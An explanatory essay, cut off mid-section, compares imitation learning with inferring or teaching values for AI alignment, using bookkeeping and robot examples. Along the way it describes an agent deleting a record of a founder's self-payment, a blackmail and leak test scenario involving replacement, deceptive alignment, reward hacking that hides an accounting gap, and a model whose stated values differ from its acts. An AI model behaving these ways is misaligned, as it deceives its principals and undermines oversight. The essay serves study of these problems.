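# Imitating aligned behaviour or modelling values: how each generalises, and how imitation errors accumulate

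## What it means to learn from demonstrations, and what it means to model values

Alignment, in AI research, means making a system act as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Much alignment training starts from examples. Developers collect cases in which a person or another AI system did the right thing, and adjust a model until it does something similar. Researchers disagree about what the model should learn from these cases. It could learn to reproduce the behaviour, or it could learn the purpose of the behaviour, as a score to maximise or as a set of values with reasons behind them, and act on that. The two approaches can lead to identical behaviour in familiar situations, but they diverge in new ones.

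### Copying a demonstrator

Suppose a company's engineers record an experienced bookkeeper at work to train an AI assistant to keep the company's books. In one recording, a manager asks her to raise last month's sales figure, and she declines. The engineers train the assistant on the recordings and deploy it. The company's founder then asks it to tidy a spreadsheet by deleting a line he says is out of date. None of the recordings contains a request like this.

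Each recording is a demonstration, which consists of a series of situations, called states, and the action the demonstrator took in each. A policy is the rule the assistant uses to pick its own actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each available action. A task's horizon, written *T*, is the number of steps in the task. The horizon might be forty for closing a month's accounts and one for looking up a balance.

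The plainest route from demonstrations to a policy is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the procedure for robots and animated characters. A person steers the machine by keyboard or joystick while software logs every state and action. Engineers then break the logs into one pool of state–action pairs and adjust the network's parameters, θ, to solve

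$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is a recorded state, $a_i$ is what the demonstrator did in it, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. A policy that gives the bookkeeper's refusal a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 on that pair. One that gives it 0.01 scores about −4.6, so training pushes hardest on the recorded actions that the policy currently makes least likely. The sum runs only over states that the demonstrator reached. Among the early successes that Santana cites is ALVINN, a system that learned to drive from camera images.

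Language models fit this scheme well. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Appending the token gives the next state. In these terms, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, is behaviour cloning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller and better-chosen set of text. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, developers pair prompts with responses from an expert, typically a person but sometimes a stronger model, and train the pretrained model to make those responses more probable. The horizon is the length of the response in tokens. For a model that works as an agent, reading files and sending emails, counting each message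 or tool use as a step is often more natural.

A learner that imitates demonstrations sees only states and actions, but its success depends on a reward function, which scores states, actions or responses by how desirable they are. In the formal set-up of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the learner tries to score nearly as well as the demonstrator on a reward function it never observes. The demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad, so a learner that faithfully copies a careless bookkeeper counts as successful.

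### What the examples leave open

The refusal in the recording has several possible explanations. Perhaps the bookkeeper never changes a figure once it is entered. Perhaps she refuses managers, or anyone who openly asks for a false number. Or perhaps she refuses because she wants the accounts to be true. A policy built on any of these can give the recorded action the same high probability, so the objective above does not distinguish between them. They lead to different actions on the founder's spreadsheet. A rule against entering false numbers allows the deletion, while a concern for true accounts leads the assistant to ask what the line records.

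In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems with training examples. The examples may cover too few kinds of situation for the model to generalise well. Even within the situations they cover, they may not determine the model's motive, because more than one motive would lead to the same acts. More examples of the same sort can improve coverage, but they don't help determine the motive unless some of them show situations where the motives would lead to different acts.

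*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies of AI agents in simulated workplaces, includes a request much like the founder's. A fictional founder who was winding up his company asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to remove a spreadsheet line that recorded a payment to himself, calling the line outdated. The agent removed it, but refused when he later asked it to change the board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. The agent therefore refused one way of falsifying a record but not another, though one transcript from a search aimed at finding failures is little evidence of how often this happens.

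### Three meanings of "modelling values"

People who want a model to learn values, and not only behaviour, can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean inferring a reward function and then optimising it. The engineers look for a scoring rule that ranks the bookkeeper's choices highest, and train the assistant to score well by it. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For language models, the evidence is more often comparisons. In the standard recipe that Zeng and colleagues set out, people choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the chosen response the higher score. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, then moves the language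 model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. Sun and van der Schaar class this recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a form of IRL because it infers an objective from human choices. The learned reward model is an explicit function, so engineers can use it to score responses that no demonstrator gave.

Others use "modelling values" to mean writing the values down and training the model on that text. Some developers write a model spec or constitution, a statement of how their model should behave and, in some cases, why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a pretrained model on a large and varied set of generated documents that discuss such a spec, before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude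 models, also use fictional stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains the AI's reasons. Training on generated text like this is called synthetic document training, or midtraining when it happens between pretraining and fine-tuning. The bookkeeping assistant would first learn from articles on why lenders and tax authorities rely on honest accounts, and then from the recordings.

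This training is still mostly copying. The model learns the documents by predicting their next token, which is the behaviour-cloning objective with an essayist as the demonstrator. It then learns from demonstrations in the ordinary way. Kutasov and colleagues also fine-tune on conversations in which the assistant explains its choices to the user, which are demonstrations that include more of the reasoning. Training material can range from a log of bare actions to a treatise on honesty, with many mixtures between them. Imitating behaviour and teaching written values therefore differ only in how much of the reasoning the imitated material includes. Optimising a reward function departs further from copying, because a response that nobody wrote can receive a high score.

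A third meaning concerns what the network represents internally. A model that learns to predict the bookkeeper's choices across thousands of cases may come to represent something like "keep the accounts true", even if no engineer asked for it, because that describes her behaviour more compactly than a list of cases. It may equally come to represent some other idea that predicts her choices just as well. Such an internal value could form under pure behaviour cloning and fail to form under training that states the value explicitly. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise a constitution without internalising it, and so recite the text while acting otherwise. Baines and colleagues produced something close to this by training a model on documents about a fictional trading charter, then fine-tuning it on examples of which a small share favoured profit over the charter. In conversation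 the model endorsed the charter about as often as a counterpart trained without those contrary examples, but in the task itself it mostly chose profit. A model's statements about its values are therefore weak evidence of what drives its choices. Its behaviour in new situations is better evidence, though still indirect.

### Two sources of unfamiliar situations

Whatever the method, the situations in use will differ from those in training. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it can arise in two ways.

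A new situation can arise even when the assistant has made no mistake, as with the founder's request. However well the assistant had copied the bookkeeper, it would still face a question that she never answered on record.

The assistant's own error may also take it into a situation the recordings don't cover. Suppose that, on the fourth step of closing the month, it posts an invoice to the wrong account. Several steps later the totals do not match, for a reason absent from the recordings because the bookkeeper never made that mistake. The assistant is now in an off-track state, one the demonstrator did not reach. It has no example to follow there, so another mistake becomes more likely. The result can be compounding error, in which total error grows faster than in proportion to the horizon. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that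 leads a robot to observations absent from its training data, and calls this policy-induced distribution shift. According to the survey, low error on the recorded data does not guarantee success once the robot has to deal with the results of its own actions.

Real failures often mix the two. Santana traces a learner's departures from the expert's path to many causes, including a finite set of demonstrations, noisy sensors, and environments where the same action can have different outcomes. The two are easier to separate when a language model writes a single answer, because only its own tokens enter the text after the prompt, so any later drift comes from the model. When the model works as an agent, each email or search result it receives adds outside text, and both sources operate at once.

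This distinction affects which remedies work. If the bookkeeper watches the assistant work and corrects it in the states it reaches, she can teach it to recover from a misposted invoice, but her corrections will not help with a request that never arises while she is watching. Understanding what accounts are for might help the assistant in both cases, provided it acts on that understanding.

### The agentic misalignment evaluation

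Much of the language-model evidence from 2026 rests on a family of tests that began with Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* experiments. The model plays Alex, an agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without human approval. It reads in its inbox that the company will replace it later that day, or that management's new direction conflicts with the goal in its instructions, or both. Other messages give it an opportunity to respond harmfully. In one scenario they reveal an executive's affair, which makes blackmail possible; in another a competitor asks for confidential defence blueprints. The designers ruled out milder options, for instance by implying that colleagues had already tried persuasion and that the chief executive could not be reached. Control versions contain neither the threat nor the conflict. Li and colleagues use the test because it differs so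 much from the short conversations in their fine-tuning data. It involves long documents and tools, the model has to find the opportunity for harm by itself, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. The forced choice makes models easy to compare, but the rates of harmful behaviour do not estimate how often such acts would occur in ordinary work.

### Where the positions part

Defenders of imitation argue that it is practical. Foster and colleagues observe that in many domains it is easier to demonstrate the wanted behaviour than to design a reward function that would produce it. Imitation also spares the learner a long period of trial and error. On this view, the main way to handle new situations is to supply better and more varied examples.

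Advocates of reward inference answer that behaviour serves a goal, and that the model should learn the goal. Sun and van der Schaar add that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing an ideal one, and that a system trained on such choices can outperform the people who demonstrated the task.

A third camp combines demonstrations with the reasons for the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles and behaviour together works better than teaching either alone. Baines and colleagues agree that developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour for every setting, but doubt that documents about values can make up for what the demonstrations lack.

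Much of the disagreement is about whether small errors compound over a long task when a system copies behaviour, and whether demonstrations can show what to do in a situation that none of them covers. Researchers also disagree about how to handle unaligned demonstrations, which are examples of behaviour the developers do not want. A behaviour-cloning system trained on a recording of a bookkeeper falsifying an entry would learn to copy it, so its engineers have reason to filter the recording out. Engineers training a reward model can use the same recording as the worse example in a comparison. Developers who teach a model the reasons for good behaviour might keep the recording and attach an explanation of what was wrong, hoping the model will learn the explanation and not the act.

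## The case for imitating aligned behaviour

Behaviour cloning aims only to match the demonstrator, which its defenders consider a safety feature. A more capable imitator only matches the demonstrator more closely, whereas a more capable optimiser finds higher-scoring actions, including some its designers never considered.

### Why copying may be safer than optimising

Suppose engineers reward the bookkeeping assistant for closing each month with matching totals, and one month the totals differ by £200. Posting £200 to a miscellaneous account would hide the gap and earn the full reward. An optimiser that tries many actions and keeps those that score well will tend to find this trick. Behaviour cloning does not search for high-scoring actions. If the bookkeeper never hides a gap in this way, an accurate copy gives the trick a low probability.

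Suppose that, in a given state, the probabilities that the copy and the bookkeeper assign to any set of actions differ by at most ε. If she would never take a particular action in that state, the copy takes it with probability at most ε. Optimisation has no comparable limit, because training can push the probability of an overrated action towards 1. But the bound for imitation covers a single step and holds only in states where the copy is close to the bookkeeper, and small chances of error accumulate over a long task.

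*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) compares alignment methods by the risk that the main system exploits the helper models used to train or check it. Its ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, put the incentive to exploit at high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low for imitation learning, and the ability to exploit at medium for both.

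Demonstrations spare engineers from having to write down what they want, which is a safety advantage as well as a practical one. The bookkeeper does not read her colleagues' private letters or get round the lock on a folder she has no permission to open. Her recorded conduct respects these limits even if nobody thought of them in advance. If a reward function omits one of them, an optimiser is free to cross it. A good enough copy of the bookkeeper would inherit her restraint, including the parts that neither she nor the engineers could put into words.

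The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets out the case for imitation in *Against mimicry*, an undated essay on the website Arbital, before arguing that it fails. What he calls a "copycat" predicts what its user would do and does that, so it would not plot to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano thinks several early objections are manageable. One is that a person's situation differs from the AI's, but she can operate the AI by remote control so that her outputs have the same format as its own. Another is that she may know something the AI cannot observe, in which case the AI predicts her action from what it does observe.

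### The argument that imitation is existentially safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the boldest version of the case. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind published it in *AI Magazine*. A draft was public by April 2024, when Grilo (2024) shared a link to it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to distinguish from one. But a sufficiently advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so they conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from such a system should have to justify every step of that prediction.

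The premise about control is weaker than the premise about extinction. Nobody has taken over the world, but nobody has had the means to, so history is poor evidence of what people would do if they had them. The discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post on the same question, credits a user called shminux with the related concern that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. If so, a faithful copy of a human would not be safe in them either. Hardly anyone wants humanity to end, however, so the argument gives more reassurance about extinction than about tyranny or more ordinary abuses of power.

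Most of the article answers six arguments that imitation is dangerous. In three of them, a goal-seeking part develops inside the imitator and takes over its behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, proposed the oldest of these arguments in 2008. He argued that predicting a person very well sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention. The part of the system that makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal, and would therefore seek complete control over humanity, which would help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would first need to model its choices as affecting the outside world. A much simpler model, in which each choice affects only the computation that ends in the prediction, fits all its experience. Engineers build computers so that calculations do not affect their surroundings, so the part would never have observed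 any wider effect. It might model much of Earth in detail and still have no model of how a choice it was considering would change one particular computer there.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain something that can plan. Cohen and Hutter take the danger to be that this planning routine finds that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. They reply that people plan rather lazily, and that predicting them does not require a perfect planner. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A planning routine takes in a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a list of actions. If the list consists of emails that would get some computers built, no computers get built until something sends them. An imitator runs the routine only to predict what a person would do.

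Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described *deceptive alignment*. In the version that Cohen and Hutter adapt to imitation, a part of the network has its own goal and knows that training will alter it if it behaves differently from a human. It therefore imitates well until deployment, and then acts on the goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the original paper concern reinforcement learning. They also argue that the part would not naturally come to believe it lives in a world that continues after the next training update, because predicting people doesn't require that belief. Finally, they argue that the scheming part does nothing useful during training except approve the output of another part, which computes what a human would do. A constant "yes" would work as well, so each update should weaken the scheming part and put its parameters to better use.

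Cohen and Hutter say this last reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. The reply about beliefs also looks weaker for language models than for predictors in general, because the text language models are trained on describes how developers train and deploy them. Cohen and Hutter could answer that knowing these facts is different from using them to choose outputs, but that is harder to establish from theory alone.

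Two further arguments suppose that the imitator misjudges where its data come from. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data. Such beings could match human behaviour for a long time and then insert a deliberate, well-timed error that served their own interests. Christiano thinks this may be correct but does not regard it as likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the hypothesis is needlessly complicated. The beings would have to pick out this world, and the right place in it, from all the worlds they might broadcast, and a predictor that can describe that choice could describe the world directly and leave out the beings. If the hypothesis that includes the beings were simpler, people should also believe it about their own observations.

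In a 2022 short story, the writer Gwern Branwen described an imitator that concludes its recent outputs belong to a story about a superintelligent AI and continues that story to its expected end. Branwen did not claim that this was likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authorship explains the data better, unless a user deliberately opens such a story. Even then, a human author does not know how to take over the world, so a copy of that author would write fiction, not a workable plan. This argument works for world conquest but is weaker for smaller harms, because any competent novelist can write a convincing blackmail email, and an agent with access to email could send it.

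### Whether copying a planner produces a planner

The remaining argument, from the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, deserves more attention than the others because it requires neither a scheming part nor a mistaken theory of the data. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) observes that people make decisions by planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to a planning process when it learns to imitate them. Krueger does not expect the learned process to be exactly right. For example, a person might plan only a few weeks ahead, or care about a goal only up to a point, while the model learns to plan without those limits. Such a system might seek resources and control to achieve its goals, though nobody has demonstrated this.

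Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument in terms of simplicity. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the former. They reply that the model has to explain the whole dataset, and that a model predicting human choices in most contexts and optimal ones in a few would be strangely cumbersome. Nobody could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, because people cannot reliably recognise them. If optimal behaviour includes taking over the world to make sure of success, every example of ordinary human effort is evidence against "achieve X optimally". A model might also learn a wrong explanation that differs only slightly from the right one, but they think an advanced learning algorithm would probably make the small correction.

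That reply holds where the correction would improve predictions on the training data. Suppose every recording shows the bookkeeper finishing a task within a day. A planner that looks one day ahead and a planner with no limit might choose the same actions throughout, in which case the training objective would not favour the bounded one. The two would act differently on a project that lasts a year. Longer and more varied demonstrations would help, as would a learning algorithm with a bias towards human-like limits. Whether today's networks have such a bias is an empirical question that neither side has settled. Krueger himself says he is considerably uncertain about how much the problem matters.

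The objection is about safety. A model that has learned to plan is more capable and will handle more tasks, but it also becomes more dangerous as its competence grows.

### Imperfect copies

Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry* starts from a different failure, which is that a machine will often be unable to do exactly what the person did because humans and machines have different abilities. An instruction to "copy" then no longer specifies what the machine should do.

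His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as she does. Under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates her best by failing every time.

Behaviour cloning's own objective leads to this result. Let *q* be the probability that the robot fails in the human way, and let ε be the tiny probability, fixed by its hardware, that it manages a fast stack. The average log-probability it gives to her trials is

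$$0.95 \log \varepsilon + 0.05 \log q$$

The robot cannot improve the first term, and the second is highest when *q* is as large as possible. Everyone wants slow, successful stacking, but it scores nothing because the person never did it.

A language model can have the same problem with knowledge instead of speed. The bookkeeper enters a tax code without hesitation because she knows it. An assistant that doesn't know the code can still copy her lack of hesitation and confidently enter the wrong one, which she would never have done.

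Defenders can reply that Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns advanced imitators, for which such gaps should be small, and that clumsy failures are unlikely to end in catastrophe. Christiano would accept part of this, since he thinks the copycat approach is more sensible than it first appears. But he denies that it guarantees "it won't do anything I wouldn't do", because an imperfect imitator's behaviour depends on how it approximates a target it cannot reach. He suggests falling back on maximisation, either by inferring a reward function or by having a rater score how well the AI's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He also wants to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

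This objection bears on both safety and capability. The robot never stacks the blocks, and its owner loses the assurance that made copying attractive.

### Whether a copy can outgrow its demonstrators

An imitator of people might never do better than people, or even keep up with them as they learn. Christiano's answer to the first problem is to have a person work with an AI assistant and train the next AI on their combined behaviour. Developers could also run a faithful copy faster than its original, or run many copies at once. These measures multiply existing skill, but they don't show that a copy can acquire new skills over years as its original would.

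Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a model cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning. He imagines a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained to predict another program's moves as that program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. The program changes its own weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, over a million rounds of play. Engineers freeze the transformer's weights after its training. To keep imitating the program as it improves, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those weight changes within its temporary internal activity. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes doubts that any practical one could.

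He draws the same conclusion about imitating people. A language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an introductory subject, but it cannot imitate how they would spend years building a field that nobody has written about. Byrnes proposes a test that, as far as he knows, nobody has run. Developers would train a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject, because each new concept depends on others and the model's weights stay fixed while it reads.

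Alex, a commenter on the post, replied that a language model need not do all its learning in one pass through the network. It can write notes, read them back and build on them, so its reasoning can take many more sequential steps than the network has layers. Byrnes answered that notes in unfamiliar terms are just more unfamiliar text, and that the model learns nothing between one reading and the next. Alex conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought further scaling and reinforcement learning might enable it. He added that automating AI research might not require much of it, because models already know the relevant fields.

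Success by current frontier systems would not settle the dispute, because they were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Byrnes also says that his argument does not rule out language models reaching superintelligence.

The objection is primarily about capability, but the obvious remedy, adding a learning process driven by reward, creates a safety problem. The system would no longer be a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer cover it. After months of being scored on whether the totals match, an assistant that began as a faithful copy of the bookkeeper could learn to post the £200 to the miscellaneous account. An imitator that copied how people learn as well as what they do would stay within the safety argument, but nobody has shown how to build one.

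### Using imitation to restrain an optimiser

RLHF already combines the two methods, because its penalty for straying ties the optimised model to the imitator it started from. With *r* for reward, π for the new policy and π₀ for the imitator, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is to gain the optimiser's skill and keep the imitator's restraint.

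Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents held in this way to a purely predictive base. They show that the restraint becomes unreliable when π₀ is a Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about what a trusted demonstrator would do.

This can happen partly because the penalty grows only logarithmically as an action becomes less likely. If the imitator gives an action probability *p*, always taking that action incurs a penalty of β log(1/*p*). The penalty is about 4.6β at a probability of 1%, and only twice that, about 9.2β, at 0.01%. If the bookkeeper herself would never take the action, a penalty measured against her own behaviour would be infinite. But an imitator that is unsure what she would do in an unfamiliar situation leaves some probability on the action,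 so the penalty is finite and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical alternative that replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". An earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describes a related imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. If it assigns 0.7 to refusing the founder's request and 0.1 to granting it, it consults the bookkeeper with the remaining probability of 0.2. This approach addresses new situations more directly than copying alone, provided the bookkeeper is available to answer and the system asks rarely enough to be useful.

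### When the aligned examples are wrong

The case for imitation assumes that the demonstrations show aligned behaviour, but trainers may not recognise it. Suppose a manager chooses which recordings of a bookkeeper's work to use for training an assistant. He keeps the months she closed quickly and discards the month she delayed closing over a missing receipt, because it looks inefficient. The assistant then learns from examples in which nobody stops to check. People who grade language-model answers can make the same kind of mistake if they prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones.

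Mislabelled demonstrations are worse than ambiguous ones, which are at least consistent with the right motive. An assistant that truly cared about accurate accounts would match the manager's selection less well than a hasty one, so the mislabelled demonstrations count as evidence against the right motive. Collecting more examples by the same method makes the problem worse. Longer tasks may also make it worse, because a week of an agent's work is harder for a reviewer to judge than one email.

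Mistakes about values are also harder to notice later than mistakes of skill. If the assistant miscalculates a tax bill, the totals don't match, which gives it a reason to look for the error. But the accounts may not reveal that it has learned to value looking helpful above being honest, and it would judge any proposal to change that value by the values it already had. The objection therefore matters more for safety than for capability.

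Defenders of imitation can fairly say that every method relying on human judgement has this problem. A reward model trained on the manager's preferences would contain the same bias, and an optimiser would search for behaviour that exploited it. By contrast, an imitator should repeat the fault about as often as it appears in the data. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction does not depend on good labels, because even carelessly chosen examples of human behaviour include none in which someone wipes out humanity.

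This argument depends on the demonstrators being human. When a stronger model writes the example responses, the student model learns to resemble its teacher, including any fault the teacher's developers missed. The premise that no human has ever done such a thing then no longer applies.

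## The case for inferring a reward function from behaviour, and how it has fared

A reward function would capture what the bookkeeper is trying to achieve, whereas a clone captures what she does in each situation. A capable system could work out the behaviour from the reward function, even in situations she never met. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function for which a given behaviour is optimal. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes when introducing the subject.

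Chess shows why a reward can be more compact than a policy. Its reward is one point for a win, half for a draw and none for a loss, while a network that plays well may need millions of parameters. The argument about transfer applies when the environment changes but the goal does not. A delivery driver's habit of turning left at the church is useless once the council closes that road, but she can still use her preference for short, quiet routes to choose a good detour. Engineers can also give the same reward to a machine with a different body. Christiano's block-stacking robot failed because it could not match a person's speed, but a robot rewarded for stacked blocks would stack them slowly.

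Ng and Russell were writing about tasks. A reward that captured the bookkeeper's values would also have to cover what she would never do to finish a task, and her recordings may contain little evidence about that.

### Fitting a reward by matching averages

People do not always act optimally, so a method that assumes they do can go wrong because of a single careless step. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose better courses of action.

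Their method starts from features, which are countable properties of a path, such as its length or its number of left turns. A path, written ζ, is a whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. If $f_\zeta$ lists the feature counts of a path and θ lists a weight for each feature, the path's reward is the weighted sum $\theta^{\top} f_\zeta$. The model gives each path the probability

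$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^{\top} f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood, which tells the engineers how to change the weights, has a simple form:

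$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The first term is the demonstrator's average feature counts and the second is the model's. If the model's paths contain more left turns than the demonstrator's, training lowers the weight on left turns. Training stops when the averages match.

Many distributions over paths would match her averages. The exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no preference that the data do not require. If her true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a model that matches her averages is guaranteed to get the same average reward, whatever her weights are. But this guarantee applies only in the environment where the averages match, so it does not establish that the inferred reward will transfer to others.

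Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of sharp turns, and fitted one set of weights for all destinations. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real one. The figure was 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route and 77.3% for an earlier IRL model that treated each turn as a separate choice. The held-out trips were on the same road network, so the result measures how well the model predicts routes, with modest transfer to new journeys.

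The 2008 method also assumes that chance has little effect on how people behave. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles chance properly by letting each action depend only on what the demonstrator could know when she took it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular form of IRL at that time.

### A blocked route

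Suppose a person steers a household robot across a room to a door 50 times. A carpet lies in the middle of the room. The route around its left side takes 10 steps, 8 of them along the left wall, and the route around its right side takes 14. The shortcut takes 6 steps, 4 of them on the carpet. She takes the left route 49 times and the shortcut once.

The engineers set the weight of a step at −0.5 and let training find the weight of a carpet tile. When the carpet weight is zero, the left route scores −5, the right route −7 and the short cut −3, so the model gives the short cut a probability of 87%. The model therefore crosses an average of 3.47 carpet tiles per trip, whereas the demonstrator averaged 0.08. Training lowers the carpet weight to about −1.44, where the two averages match. The short cut then scores about −8.8 and has a probability of 2%.

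Then somebody puts a cupboard in the gap between the carpet and the left wall. A clone trained on the 50 trips has no example of what to do at the cupboard. Every recorded trip through that spot continued forwards, so it may keep pushing. A planner using the inferred reward compares the two remaining routes and goes round on the right, a route nobody demonstrated.

To do this, the planner needs a map that includes the cupboard and a way to search for routes, as well as the reward. A clone needs neither the map nor the search, and it might also learn to find a way round if it were trained in many rooms with obstacles. The advantage of inferring the reward is that the planner got round the cupboard without any such recordings.

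### Different rewards, same behaviour

The engineers chose to count carpet tiles. If they had counted tiles along the left wall instead, training would have given each of those tiles a weight of about +0.74, implying that the demonstrator likes the left wall.

| Route | Trips recorded | Reward if she avoids carpet | Probability | Reward if she likes the left wall | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
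| Left | 49 | −5.0 | 86% | +0.9 | 98% |
| Short cut | 1 | −8.8 | 2% | −3.0 | 2% |
| Right | 0 | −7.0 | 12% | −7.0 | under 0.1% |

The wrong explanation fits slightly better, because the demonstrator never went right. If training could also adjust the penalty for each step, the two explanations would fit equally well. But once the cupboard blocks the left route, a planner rewarded for being near the left wall takes the short cut over the carpet. As with the bookkeeper's refusal, more recordings of the same sort would not identify the motive, but a few from a room where the carpet touches the left wall would. IRL therefore needs varied demonstrations as much as behaviour cloning does.

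Researchers have known about this ambiguity from the beginning. Ng and Russell's paper starts by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, the set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. The maximum-entropy model rules out the zero reward whenever the demonstrator has clear preferences, because a zero reward would make all paths equally likely.

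A subtler ambiguity survives even with unlimited data from one environment. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward *r* for moving from state *s* to state *s′* with

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is 5 on the doormat and zero elsewhere. The robot gains 5 points when it steps on to the doormat and loses them when it steps off. Over a whole path the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the difference between the end and the start. Every route from the same start to the same door changes by the same amount, so the best route stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping always leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward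 Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that it also preserves the difference in value between any two policies, good or bad.

Shaping is therefore harmless while the environment stays the same. "Likes the left wall" is a worse error than shaping because it ranks the short cut above the right-hand route, while "avoids carpet" ranks the right-hand route higher.

### Separating values from mistakes

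The demonstrator crossed the carpet once, which could reflect a preference or a mistake. The maximum-entropy model interprets the crossing by assuming a particular relationship between reward and behaviour. One might hope to learn this relationship from behaviour too, by choosing the simplest account of the person's values and planning that fits what they did.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that this cannot work. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour, perhaps badly. Suppose the bookkeeper spends an hour looking for a receipt worth £3. She may value complete records and plan well, or she may value her employer's time and have planned badly.

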